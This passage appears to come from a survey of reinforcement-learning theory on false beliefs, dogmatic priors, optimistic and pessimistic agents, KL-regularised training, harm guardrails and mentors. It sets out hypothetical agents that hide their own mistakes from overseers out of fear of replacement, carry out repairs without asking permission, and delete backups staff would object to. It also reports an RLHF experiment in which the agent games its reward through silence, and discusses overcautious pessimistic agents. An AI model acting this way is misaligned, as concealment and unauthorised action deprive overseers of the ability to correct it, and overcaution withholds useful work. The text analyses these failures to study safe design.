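These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind them unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a programming language natural. One proposal is to require a short translation program between the chosen language and a standard one. For ε = 0.01, however, ordinary programs need only seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language, and the translation in the other direction grows with the length of the policy's description, so a dogma about a simple policy could pass this test. The proposal also assumes that there is a standard language. In the forum discussion,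 Armstrong guessed that an ordinary language such as C++, with nothing odd added, would avoid the problem. Another participant suspected that only a language designed to cause the problem would have it, and Armstrong agreed but pointed out that this wasn't a proof.

The theorem therefore shows that a universal prior can contain a ruinous dogma, but gives no reason to think that a prior chosen in good faith will. Orseau's result from the first section applies to every universal prior, but shows only that AIXI gets stuck in some environment, possibly one that nobody will ever encounter. We can't infer from either result how likely a real agent is to hold a dangerous false belief. Together, however, they show that planning rationally, giving every computable hypothesis some probability and having unlimited computing power are not enough to prevent it.

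### False fear, false hope and harm that costs the agent nothing

A dogma of this kind is an extreme false fear, and milder false fears go untested for the same reason. False hope usually doesn't last as long, because an agent that expects enough from an action will try it and get a worse result than it expected. This makes incomplete learning look reassuring, because the errors that last seem to be the ones that hold an agent back.

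But an agent can safely learn from disappointment only if it can go back afterwards. If it can't, the test may itself be the catastrophe, and the correction comes too late to help. The agent's mistake also has to lower its reward. Suppose a factory agent earns reward for output and wrongly believes that nobody minds the waste it releases into a river. Output stays high whether people mind or not. The agent may never observe the harm, in which case its belief doesn't change. Or it may come to understand the harm perfectly and still release the waste, because that remains the plan with the highest expected reward.

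Three invented examples show what such errors could look like in ordinary work. In the first, an agent that keeps a company's accounts has entered a wrong figure. It earns 0.7 per step. It believes that if it reports the mistake, there is a 0.9 probability that it will be permanently replaced, which has a value of 0, and a 0.1 probability that its overseers will fix the cause and its reward will rise to 0.8. Reporting is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the agent, less than the 0.7 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent. It would report the mistake only if it thought the probability of replacement was below 1/8. In fact, the overseers would never replace an agent for reporting a mistake. But because the agent conceals this error and the next one, it gets no evidence about how they would have reacted.

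In the second illustration, an agent arranges repairs for a landlord and wrongly expects its manager to refuse any request for permission. The manager would approve most requests and refuse only the dangerous ones. The agent sees no point in asking, so it goes ahead without permission. Its false fear of asking makes it less restrained, because the manager has no chance to stop a dangerous repair.

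In the third, an agent that looks after a hospital's computers deletes old backups to make the system faster. It is 95 per cent confident that the staff will welcome this, but they would object strongly if they knew. Suppose that unwelcome deletions have a 5 per cent chance of coming to light each month. After a year without complaints, the agent's estimate of the probability that it did something unwelcome has fallen from 5 per cent to just under 3 per cent. Although the agent updated its beliefs correctly, the test has strengthened its false hope. It will learn of its mistake when someone needs a backup and complains, but by then the files can't be recovered.

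An agent could correct some of these errors without a test. If the accounting agent could read how its overseers had treated earlier reports, and took those records as evidence about its own case, it might stop expecting a bad outcome. The records would not weaken a full dogmatic prior, however, because the hell environment assigns them the same probabilities as the ordinary prior does.

A defender of incomplete learning can reply that an agent's false belief that a harmless action is deadly only makes it less useful, which is acceptable if the agent also avoids actions that really are deadly. This is true when the alternative to the feared action is harmless. For example, a laboratory agent that wrongly believes a new reaction is dangerous leaves the chemicals on the shelf, which hurts nobody.

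But agents often do work in which holding back does harm. If an agent that controls a dam wrongly believes that opening the spillway will destroy it, the agent keeps the gates shut while the water rises. Obedience can also do harm. An agent that expects terrible consequences from refusing an instruction will carry out a harmful one, and an agent attached to a fixed routine will keep following it after circumstances have made the routine dangerous. In the accounting and repair examples, the agent falsely fears the channels through which people would notice and correct its errors, which makes its other errors harder to correct too.

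The reply is most convincing for agents with few responsibilities, whose inaction changes little. It becomes less convincing the more people depend on an agent, because they plan on the assumption that it will act when it should.

### Whether forced experience would help

If an agent won't test its beliefs on its own, its designers could force it to. A participant in the 2015 discussion proposed a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it produce many different actions. The agent would then observe the results and learn that it isn't in hell. He expected all universal priors to lead to the same conclusions if the phase were long enough, although he granted that a ridiculous prior would require an extremely long one.

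The method works quickly against the dogma in Leike and Hutter's proof. The hell environment allows only zeros after a departure from the policy, so a single forced departure followed by anything other than zeros refutes it. But a slightly different prior could concentrate its weight on an environment that punishes only departures made after step one million. If the learning phase ended before then, the odds in favour of that environment would be unchanged.

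The main objection in the discussion concerned false hope. Another participant asked how an operator could know when the agent had explored enough, and gave the previous section's example of an agent whose prior leads it to expect good things if someone blows up the sun. Supervised practice gives the operator no evidence against this belief, which could be refuted only by forcing the agent to destroy the sun.

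The objector concluded that a learning phase is either unnecessary or insufficient. An agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced, while an agent with a bad one may finish the phase still holding a belief that later leads to disaster. He allowed that a learning phase would be useful for "semi-good" priors, which might exist and would reliably become good after a certain amount of forced exploration, but he knew of no one who had proposed such a prior.

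The proposer had an answer to the first half of this dilemma. Even if designers found a formula for the right prior, a real agent couldn't work out all of its consequences at once. Its early beliefs would only approximate the ones the formula implies, so it would need a period of learning anyway. He had earlier suggested that while an AI is less intelligent than people, it should follow learning rules whose guarantees don't rely on a prior, and switch to Bayesian planning only later. The objector was sceptical of a related idea, an initial stage in which the agent would think about mathematics without outside input. He thought that if an agent couldn't learn mathematics and deal with the world at the same time, its basic design was at fault.

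A learning phase seems worthwhile for reversible actions, where forced experience can remove false fears with little harm, but it can't remove a false hope about an irreversible action. It also relies on the operator to know which actions are safe to force, so the operator's knowledge in effect replaces the agent's during the phase.

### What an agent infers from its own survival

The hospital agent became more confident because nothing bad had happened yet. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that surviving similarly makes an agent more confident that it will keep surviving. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. The probabilities that AIXI's world-models assign to the possible next observations can total less than 1, and they interpret the missing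 probability as the chance that the agent dies at that step. They show that an agent maximising expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent reward of 0.

Every world-model in which the agent can die has a safe counterpart, which keeps the relative probabilities of the possible observations but rescales them to total 1, so that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a risky step, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of the risky model against the safe one by the chance of surviving that step. Suppose the true risk of death is 1 per cent per step and the two models start out equally probable. The odds against the risky model are then about 2.7 to 1 after 100 steps and about 152 to 1 after 500. Only one agent in 152 would survive 500 steps, and it would be almost certain that it had never been in danger, even though its risk at the next step would still be 1 per cent.

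Only the agent's death could shift the odds back towards the risky world-model, and a dead agent cannot update. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability that the actions it takes will kill it falls to zero in the limit, whatever the true probability is.

The result doesn't cover actions the agent avoids. Martin and colleagues give the example of an environment with a safe action and a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and on the safe path a world-model in which jumping is fatal makes the same predictions as one in which it isn't, so AIXI goes on believing that jumping might kill it. As they put it, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." The belief is justified in this example, but AIXI would keep it even if the cliff were harmless.

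This makes the problem of accumulating risks from the previous section worse. An agent that accepts a small chance of destruction for a worthwhile gain, and survives, will rate the same gamble as safer next time. Its caution fades for the risks it runs and stays intact for those it avoids, and neither change depends on how dangerous the actions really are. (This assumes that rewards are positive. If all rewards are negative, death becomes the best outcome available, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it.)

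The effect can be very slow. If the risk is one in a million per step, surviving a million steps only reduces the odds of the risky world-model to 37 per cent of what they were. An agent that had watched similar machines break down would probably also start with a low probability for the twin, the world-model in which other machines break but the agent never can. But those breakdowns aren't direct evidence against the twin, because both world-models predict them equally well, so each step the agent survives still moves it towards believing that it is safe.

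### Beliefs that nobody's behaviour contradicts

The accounting agent is wrong about people rather than physics. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) showed how such errors can persist among players in a game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it only has to be a best response to what the player believes about the others. These beliefs must be correct about everything that happens during play, but they can be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes. The players can therefore repeat the game indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

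Suppose the accounting agent can report a mistake or stay silent, and its overseer would thank it for reporting. The agent expects punishment, so it stays silent and its belief is never tested. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the agent would actually do better by reporting. Silence could also arise in a Nash equilibrium if the overseer really would punish the agent. An outside observer would see the same silence in both cases and couldn't tell whether the agent's fear was justified.

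Fudenberg and Levine also looked for conditions under which players with such mistaken beliefs still reach the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. One of their theorems gave such conditions, but Kamada (2010) disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

Players can sometimes use what they know about each other's payoffs to work out what they have never observed. Self-confirming equilibrium leaves out this reasoning because it puts no prior restrictions on what players believe, as Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) proposed a refinement that includes it. If the accounting agent knows that the overseer benefits from hearing about mistakes, it can infer that she has no reason to punish a report. An agent that understands what its overseers want may therefore lose some false fears without testing them. But it may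 be wrong about what they want, and that belief can also go untested.

The harm these false beliefs do also depends on what the players know at the start. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in which each player knows their own payoffs and starts with beliefs compatible with the others' true strategies. Players who update these beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict future play accurately, and their behaviour approaches that of a Nash equilibrium.

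In a subjective equilibrium, each player responds optimally to their own beliefs, and play unfolds just as those beliefs predict. Further updating can then only reinforce the beliefs, as Kalai and Lehrer point out in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*. Even so, if every player sees what the others do, their behaviour approximates a Nash equilibrium. Learning offers less protection when players lack objective knowledge of the game. According to Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), such players still converge, but to a subjective equilibrium. One of their examples is a single gambler facing several slot machines, much like Rothschild's seller.

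AI agents are often in this weaker position, because they have to learn what reward each action brings and see only part of what others do. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proved that in any environment with several agents, any policies that don't involve chance form a subjective equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, one agent may poison a river while another looks on, and each may be responding optimally to beliefs that its experience never contradicts. Like the dogmatic prior theorem, the proposition shows only that such beliefs exist. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that rational learning doesn't guarantee a good outcome, even if the agents gave the truth some probability from the start.

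Embedded agents treat themselves as part of the world they model, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. This can help agents cooperate. An agent playing against an identical copy of itself can infer that if it cooperates, the copy will too. But the same kind of inference can make a dogma harder to escape. An ordinary dogmatic agent believes that departing from its policy will cause disaster. An embedded agent might instead treat its own departure as evidence that it lives in a universe where rewards are low. It then avoids departing even if it doesn't think departing would cause anything bad.

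Limited planning can make matters worse. Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. Other researchers had conjectured that one such agent, Self-AIXI, would come to act like a full planner under any reasonable set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues used Leike and Hutter's idea to construct a counterexample. For some choice of programming language and some computable environment, the agent never settles on the best response even to its own beliefs.

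They recommend more active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to help agents escape such traps, but they also cite Cohen and colleagues' finding that such exploration can incapacitate the agent. They write that finding a way to overcome dogmatic beliefs while exploring safely "remains a critical open challenge in the field".

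## Optimism and pessimism as design choices

Designers can influence how boldly a Bayes-optimal agent explores only through its prior. If they don't require Bayes-optimality, they could also change the rule that turns the agent's beliefs into a decision. The agent could plan for the best case or the worst case among the world-models it takes seriously, instead of averaging over its world-models. An optimistic agent and a pessimistic agent with the same prior and the same evidence would then stop experimenting at very different points, and would tend to end up with different false beliefs.

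### Planning for the best case or the worst

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimistic agent. It takes a finite set of world-models, looks for the combination of policy and world-model with the highest value, and follows that policy:

optimistic score of a policy = highest value of the policy in any world-model in the set

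Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reverse this rule. Their agent picks the policy whose worst case is best:

pessimistic score of a policy = lowest value of the policy in any world-model in the set

A number β between 0 and 1 determines the pessimist's set. The agent adds world-models to the set, starting with the one with the highest posterior probability, until their combined probability exceeds β. Suppose four world-models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. With β = 0.85 the set contains the first two, and with β = 0.95 it contains the first three. The agent recalculates the set at every step, so a world-model drops out once the evidence makes it improbable enough.

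Any world-model with a probability of at least 1 − β must be in the set, because the probabilities of the others can't add up to more than β. At β = 0.95, if a world-model with a probability of 5 per cent predicts that a plan leads to ruin, the plan gets the score of a ruined agent, however good it looks in every other world-model. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a game, since the agent plans as though an opponent chose the world-model.

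Sunehag and Hutter also describe the difference in terms of bets. If a Bayes-optimal agent turns down a bet, it is willing to take the other side. An optimist may accept both sides, because each looks profitable in some world-model, and a pessimist may refuse both. An agent that makes one choice after another rarely has the chance to accept both sides at once, which would be foolish. If the agent sees only the outcomes of bets it accepts, being willing to bet also helps it learn.

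### A gamble that cannot be taken back

Suppose an agent has a known action that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. It could instead take a new, irreversible action, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever in world-model A and 0 forever in world-model B. The optimist considers both world-models, whatever their probabilities.

| Agent | New action's score if A has probability 0.9 | Choice | New action's score if A has probability 0.1 | Choice |
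|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 | New | 1 | New |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.9 | New | 0.1 | Known |
| Pessimist, β = 0.85 | 1 | New | 0 | Known |
| Pessimist, β = 0.95 | 0 | Known | 0 | Known |

When A has a probability of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent accepts a one-in-ten chance of permanent ruin. The pessimist with β = 0.85 accepts it too, because A alone covers more than 0.85 of its beliefs and B therefore never enters the set. Only the pessimist with β = 0.95 refuses. When A has a probability of 0.1, every agent except the optimist refuses.

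A Bayes-optimal agent is therefore not necessarily cautious. If designers want an agent to refuse a 10 per cent risk of ruin for a doubled reward, they need something other than maximising expected reward to produce that refusal.

A mild pessimist can be more reckless than a Bayes-optimal agent. If the known action gave a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent would keep it, since the new action averages only 0.9. The pessimist with β = 0.85 would still try the new action, because it ignores B and scores that action at 1. This pessimism protects only against dangers probable enough to enter the set, so β has to be high for the agent to be cautious about unlikely catastrophes.

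### Why optimism suits mistakes that can be undone

An optimistic agent can't stay stuck with a false fear for long, at least if its set of world-models is finite and includes the true one. Sunehag and Hutter (2012) prove this for deterministic environments in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*. The agent follows the best policy in its most promising world-model until something happens that contradicts the model, then discards the model and chooses again. Because the set is finite, the agent eventually stops discarding models, and the one it follows from then on correctly predicts every reward it receives. That model promised at least as much reward as the true one, which was also in the set, so the agent receives the best attainable reward.

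Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is more than 0.01 below the best attainable for at most about 46 steps per world-model. The total is small for ten models but large for a million, which is roughly how many twenty yes-or-no uncertainties produce. In their later paper, they build environments out of "laws", each of which describes only part of what happens, and obtain a bound that grows with the number of laws rather than the number of world-models.

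The two-action example from the first section shows both the benefit and the drawback of optimism. Suppose the agent knows that action 1 will start to give reward at some step from 0 to 99, or never. The Bayes-optimal agent accepts at most one failed test after step 8. The optimist tests action 1 at every step, because one remaining world-model predicts that the reward will start now. If the reward starts at step 50, the optimist finds out immediately and doubles its reward from then on. If it never starts, the optimist tests action 1 a hundred times and gives up 50 units of reward before it stops. With no upper limit on the possible starting step, it would never stop. Sunehag and Hutter therefore need a set of world-models that is finite or grows slowly.

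All of this is sensible where a failed test loses the agent a little reward. But an agent can meet a guarantee of asymptotic optimality even after ruining itself, which is why Sunehag and Hutter consider such guarantees more directly meaningful in environments where the agent can always recover. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy from the start, shrinks to zero, but only under the similar condition that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

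Optimism is still more selective than pure exploration. Sunehag and Hutter imagine one option that returns between 0 and 0.3 and another that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that is purely exploring, such as BayesExp during its bursts, may choose the first because its return is more uncertain. An optimist would not, because the first option's highest possible return is below the second's lowest. But an optimist would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over the one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8, even though its average is lower if all values in the range are equally likely.

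They also suggest a hybrid for dangerous environments. The agent first pessimistically rules out every action that leads to disaster in at least one world-model, then chooses optimistically among the rest. This resembles Shah's proposal to explore only where no answer could do permanent damage. The hybrid fails in the heaven-and-hell example, where the pessimistic step rules out both actions.

### Why pessimism suits learning from fixed data

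Optimism works because the agent tries the actions it overrates and learns that they are worse than it expected. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed record of what others did, so it can't try those actions and nothing corrects its errors.

Suppose a program uses old hospital records to choose treatments. The records contain a standard treatment with a well-established value of 0.6 and ten rare ones, each really worth 0.5. The rare treatments have so few cases that the program's estimate of each is off by 0.2, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 1,023 in 1,024. Picking the highest estimate favors the options with the largest overestimates, so a program that does this will then choose a rare treatment with an estimated value of 0.7 and a true value of 0.5.

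If the program could keep learning from new patients, it would try the overrated treatments, get worse results than estimated, and return to the standard one. With fixed data, it makes the same choice for every patient. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. With a penalty of 0.2, the rare treatments score 0.5 at most, and the program stays with the standard one. But it would also pass over a rare treatment whose true value was 0.9 if the records happened to put it at 0.7.

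Instead of using a penalty, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues' method in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* looks for the sequence of actions with the highest return in the least favourable environment that fits the recorded data. This requires a limit on how fast the outcome of an action can change as the situation changes, because otherwise anything could happen a short distance from the data. With such a limit, the worst case gets worse the further a plan moves from recorded experience, so the method tends to choose plans that stay close to it.

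Sunehag and Hutter make the same distinction in general terms. When people only predict, they usually combine a set of possible probabilities with caution, but an agent that must produce its own experience needs to take risks to learn how to succeed.

### Training on human ratings

The sign of the adjustment matters in the same way when developers train a language model on human feedback. In the usual procedure, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to assign answers a numerical reward, and the developers train the language model to produce high-reward answers. They also add a penalty for departing from the base policy, the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones.

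*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that this standard objective aims for:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

Here b sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the pessimistic agent's β.) Training thus tilts the base policy towards answers with high rewards.

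Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base policy gives the familiar one with probability 0.99, and its reward is known to be 0.6. It gives the unusual one with probability 0.01, and the ratings so far show only that its reward lies between 0.2 and 1. If b is 0.1 and the developers use the midpoint of 0.6, the two rewards are equal and the unusual answer keeps its 1 per cent share. Its share rises to 36 per cent if they use the top of the range and falls to about 0.02 per cent if they use the bottom.

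If people will keep rating new answers, the optimistic figure is clearly better. The unusual answer appears often enough for people to judge it, and if they dislike it, the next round of training can correct the mistake. The pessimistic figure is better when rating has finished and the model is about to go into use. Training for high rewards favours answers that the reward model overrates, for the same reason as with the rare treatments, and nobody will be there to correct those errors.

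### The weakness of staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty is a kind of caution, since it discourages unfamiliar behaviour even when the reward is high. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it will not reliably restrain a more advanced agent. The base policy is a learned imitation of people, and an imitator that reasons carefully can't be sure which actions people would never take in a situation it hasn't seen.

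Their paper measures KL divergence in nats. If an agent adopts with certainty a behaviour that had probability p under the base policy, it diverges from that policy by ln(1/p) nats, which is about 10 nats for a probability of 1 in 22,000. If people would never do something, its true probability is zero, and an agent certain to do it would diverge infinitely from them. But a careful imitator might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it lacks the evidence to rule it out. The agent could then do something no person would do while diverging from the imitator by only about 7 nats.

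The proof of their main theorem uses the same fact that lets false beliefs persist in earlier sections. For any model of how people behave, there is a second model that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts behaviour that pursues reward as well as possible. The second model needs a slightly longer program, say by 20 bits, so its prior is about a million times smaller. Until the event occurs, no amount of training data changes the odds between the two. Once it occurs, the agent can switch to the behaviour the second model predicts for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. Designers also cannot rely on experience to eliminate simple unprecedented events. The simplest one remaining becomes more complex as experience grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows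 without limit.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, the base model played the student, and the agent received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The conversation was limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for departing from the base model. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model itself continued the pattern, so further silence used almost none of the budget.

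Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 89 per cent of cases and better than the 10-nat agents' in 85 per cent. The agents' teaching was bad but not dangerous. The result also leaves open whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, which is a step in the theory, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons.

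Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, if one model gives "ask the manager" a probability of 0.7 and "go ahead" 0.3, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks for help. If the true model is in the set and the person would never take some action, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and no finite budget lets the agent take it. They sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They don't know how to build such an imitator with a practical amount of computation, so they couldn't test it.

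### An experiment with traps

The agents discussed so far assign a probability to every world-model, even if they then ignore some of the information. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, lets an agent leave some of these probabilities unspecified. Part of the motivation is that no agent can have an exact model of the world it lives in. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large to work with. An infra-Bayesian agent can average over the questions where probabilities make sense and assume the worst on the others.

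*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a small working infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an opponent may be choosing them. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. By design, it doesn't learn which machine is better, and it doesn't switch even if the first has paid more for a long time, because an opponent could be luring it.

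Their trap experiment bears more directly on the dispute about safety. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, there are no other payoffs. In a risky world, each pull of the better machine also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000 (the reported losses imply a 1 per cent chance and runs of 100 pulls). The Bayesian agents start with some probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which machine is better, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky.

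| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Bayesian agent's prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
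| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With an accurate prior, the greedy Bayesian agent is as safe as the infra-Bayesian one. With a badly wrong prior, it suffers a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A pull of the better machine in a risky world loses 10 units on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward should avoid that machine if the probability of a risky world is above about 4 per cent. The wrong prior puts this probability at 1 per cent, so the agent pulls, and every pull without a catastrophe lowers the probability further. Thompson sampling hardly helps, because it uses the same wrong prior.

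The last two rows show the downside of caution. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent works out which machine gives more reward and then avoids it because it might contain the trap. A median loss of 39.6 means that in at least half the runs it played the worse machine at least 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent had catastrophes in 1.5 per cent of runs, which at 1,000 units each is an average loss of 15 units per run. If −1,000 fairly measures how bad a catastrophe is, caution lost more reward than it saved.

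Aryal and colleagues show, in a very small test, that pessimism can protect an agent from a wrong probability. The designers had included the right trap among the agent's hypotheses, so pessimism didn't have to protect it from an unknown danger. If the agent had never considered a trap in the better machine, pessimism would have given it no reason to be cautious about that machine.

### A guardrail that assumes the worst about harm

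Designers can also confine pessimism to a separate check on the agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. The agent can use any of the remaining actions to pursue reward.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their opinions could hide a minority's correct warning, whereas the most worried member's estimate of the harm is always at least as high as the correct one. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the guardrail takes into account only the worried members whose theories are plausible enough.

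One version, for independent samples from the same source, picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. Suppose theory A has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 1 per cent chance of harm, while theory B has a probability of 0.1 and predicts 50 per cent. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses B's figure of 50 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, this cautious guardrail would block the action, while one that used the ordinary average of 5.9 per cent would allow it. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data the cautious estimate is never below the true chance of harm, but they don't show how much data is enough.

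A second version of the guardrail drops the assumption of independent samples, which an agent's own experience rarely satisfies. It ranks theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm.

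This also gives some protection against a false belief that no ordinary evidence would correct. An agent may be unsure whether "harm" means that harm has occurred or that someone has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, both readings fit everything the agent sees, so their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both readings. If the reading based on actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

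Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Each of 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 steps. With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

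Because the agent in the experiment started with 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the proof guarantees safety with 95 per cent confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. At values that small, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The limit on harm also applies to each action separately. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10 per cent, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk together have a 93 per cent chance of killing the agent.

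### The cost of excess pessimism

An agent can be too pessimistic to be useful. An early method, published by Matthias Heger in 1994, chose the action with the best worst-case return. According to Cohen and Hutter, who draw on a later survey, Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. One possible reason is that the rule can't distinguish between actions with the same worst case. If leaving the house and staying at home could both conceivably end in death, the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Gaskett's own, milder variant valued an action by assuming that at each later step the agent would, with some probability, take the worst action instead of the best.

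*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) illustrates the same problem. The paper treats an agent as happy when things go better than it expected. An agent that always expected less than the worst possible outcome would be happy at every step, but it wouldn't act sensibly.

Restricting the worst case to plausible world-models, as Cohen and Hutter do, makes the agent less timid but still leaves it with many false fears. If the agent in the gamble between A and B can return to the known action after one bad step, it faces the same test as in the first section. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 runs that test if A has a probability above 1/11. The pessimist with β = 0.95 compares a worst-case value of 0.45 with the known action's 0.5, and refuses unless A has a probability above 0.95. Only the test can distinguish A from B, so a pessimist that starts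 with A at 0.9 will never try the new action, even though it is very probably twice as good and trying it would risk very little reward.

False fears of this kind are also much easier to create in a pessimist. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior had to make hell a hundred times as probable as everything else to keep a Bayes-optimal agent on a policy worth little more than 0.01. A pessimist with β = 0.95 will follow the policy enforced by a hell environment to which it assigns a probability of 5 per cent, as long as that policy has some value in the worst case. If the enforced policy is harmful, pessimism makes the agent more likely to stick to it.

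More evidence doesn't necessarily solve this, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action that nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would refute some of these theories without the agent taking the risk. Cohen and Hutter include a mentor in the design of their pessimistic agent, and their proofs about its safety and performance depend on that mentor.

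## Pessimistic agents that learn from a mentor

A pessimistic agent that learns alone permanently overestimates the danger of many actions, but if it ran every test, it would eventually destroy itself. Some researchers conclude that an agent's restraint is both safe and useful only if someone trusted does the exploring. In formal versions of this idea, the agent can let a mentor choose an action. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

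The accounting agent described earlier shows the appeal of learning from a mentor. It hides its mistakes because it falsely expects its overseers to replace it for reporting one. If a human bookkeeper sometimes acted in its place, reported a mistake and came to no harm, the agent would have evidence against that expectation without taking the risk itself.

A supervisor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach when the supervisor can recognise danger in time, because it interferes least with the agent. But they think a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and so may not recognise it when an agent starts it. A mentor only has to act safely, which is easier than spotting every unsafe plan an agent might try.

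### Letting someone else explore

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee. It has a prior over world-models and another over the mentor's possible policies. Most of the time, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward. At each step it calculates how much it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Mentee explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions. Inq decides when to explore in nearly the same way, but then follows the most informative policy it can find, however dangerous.

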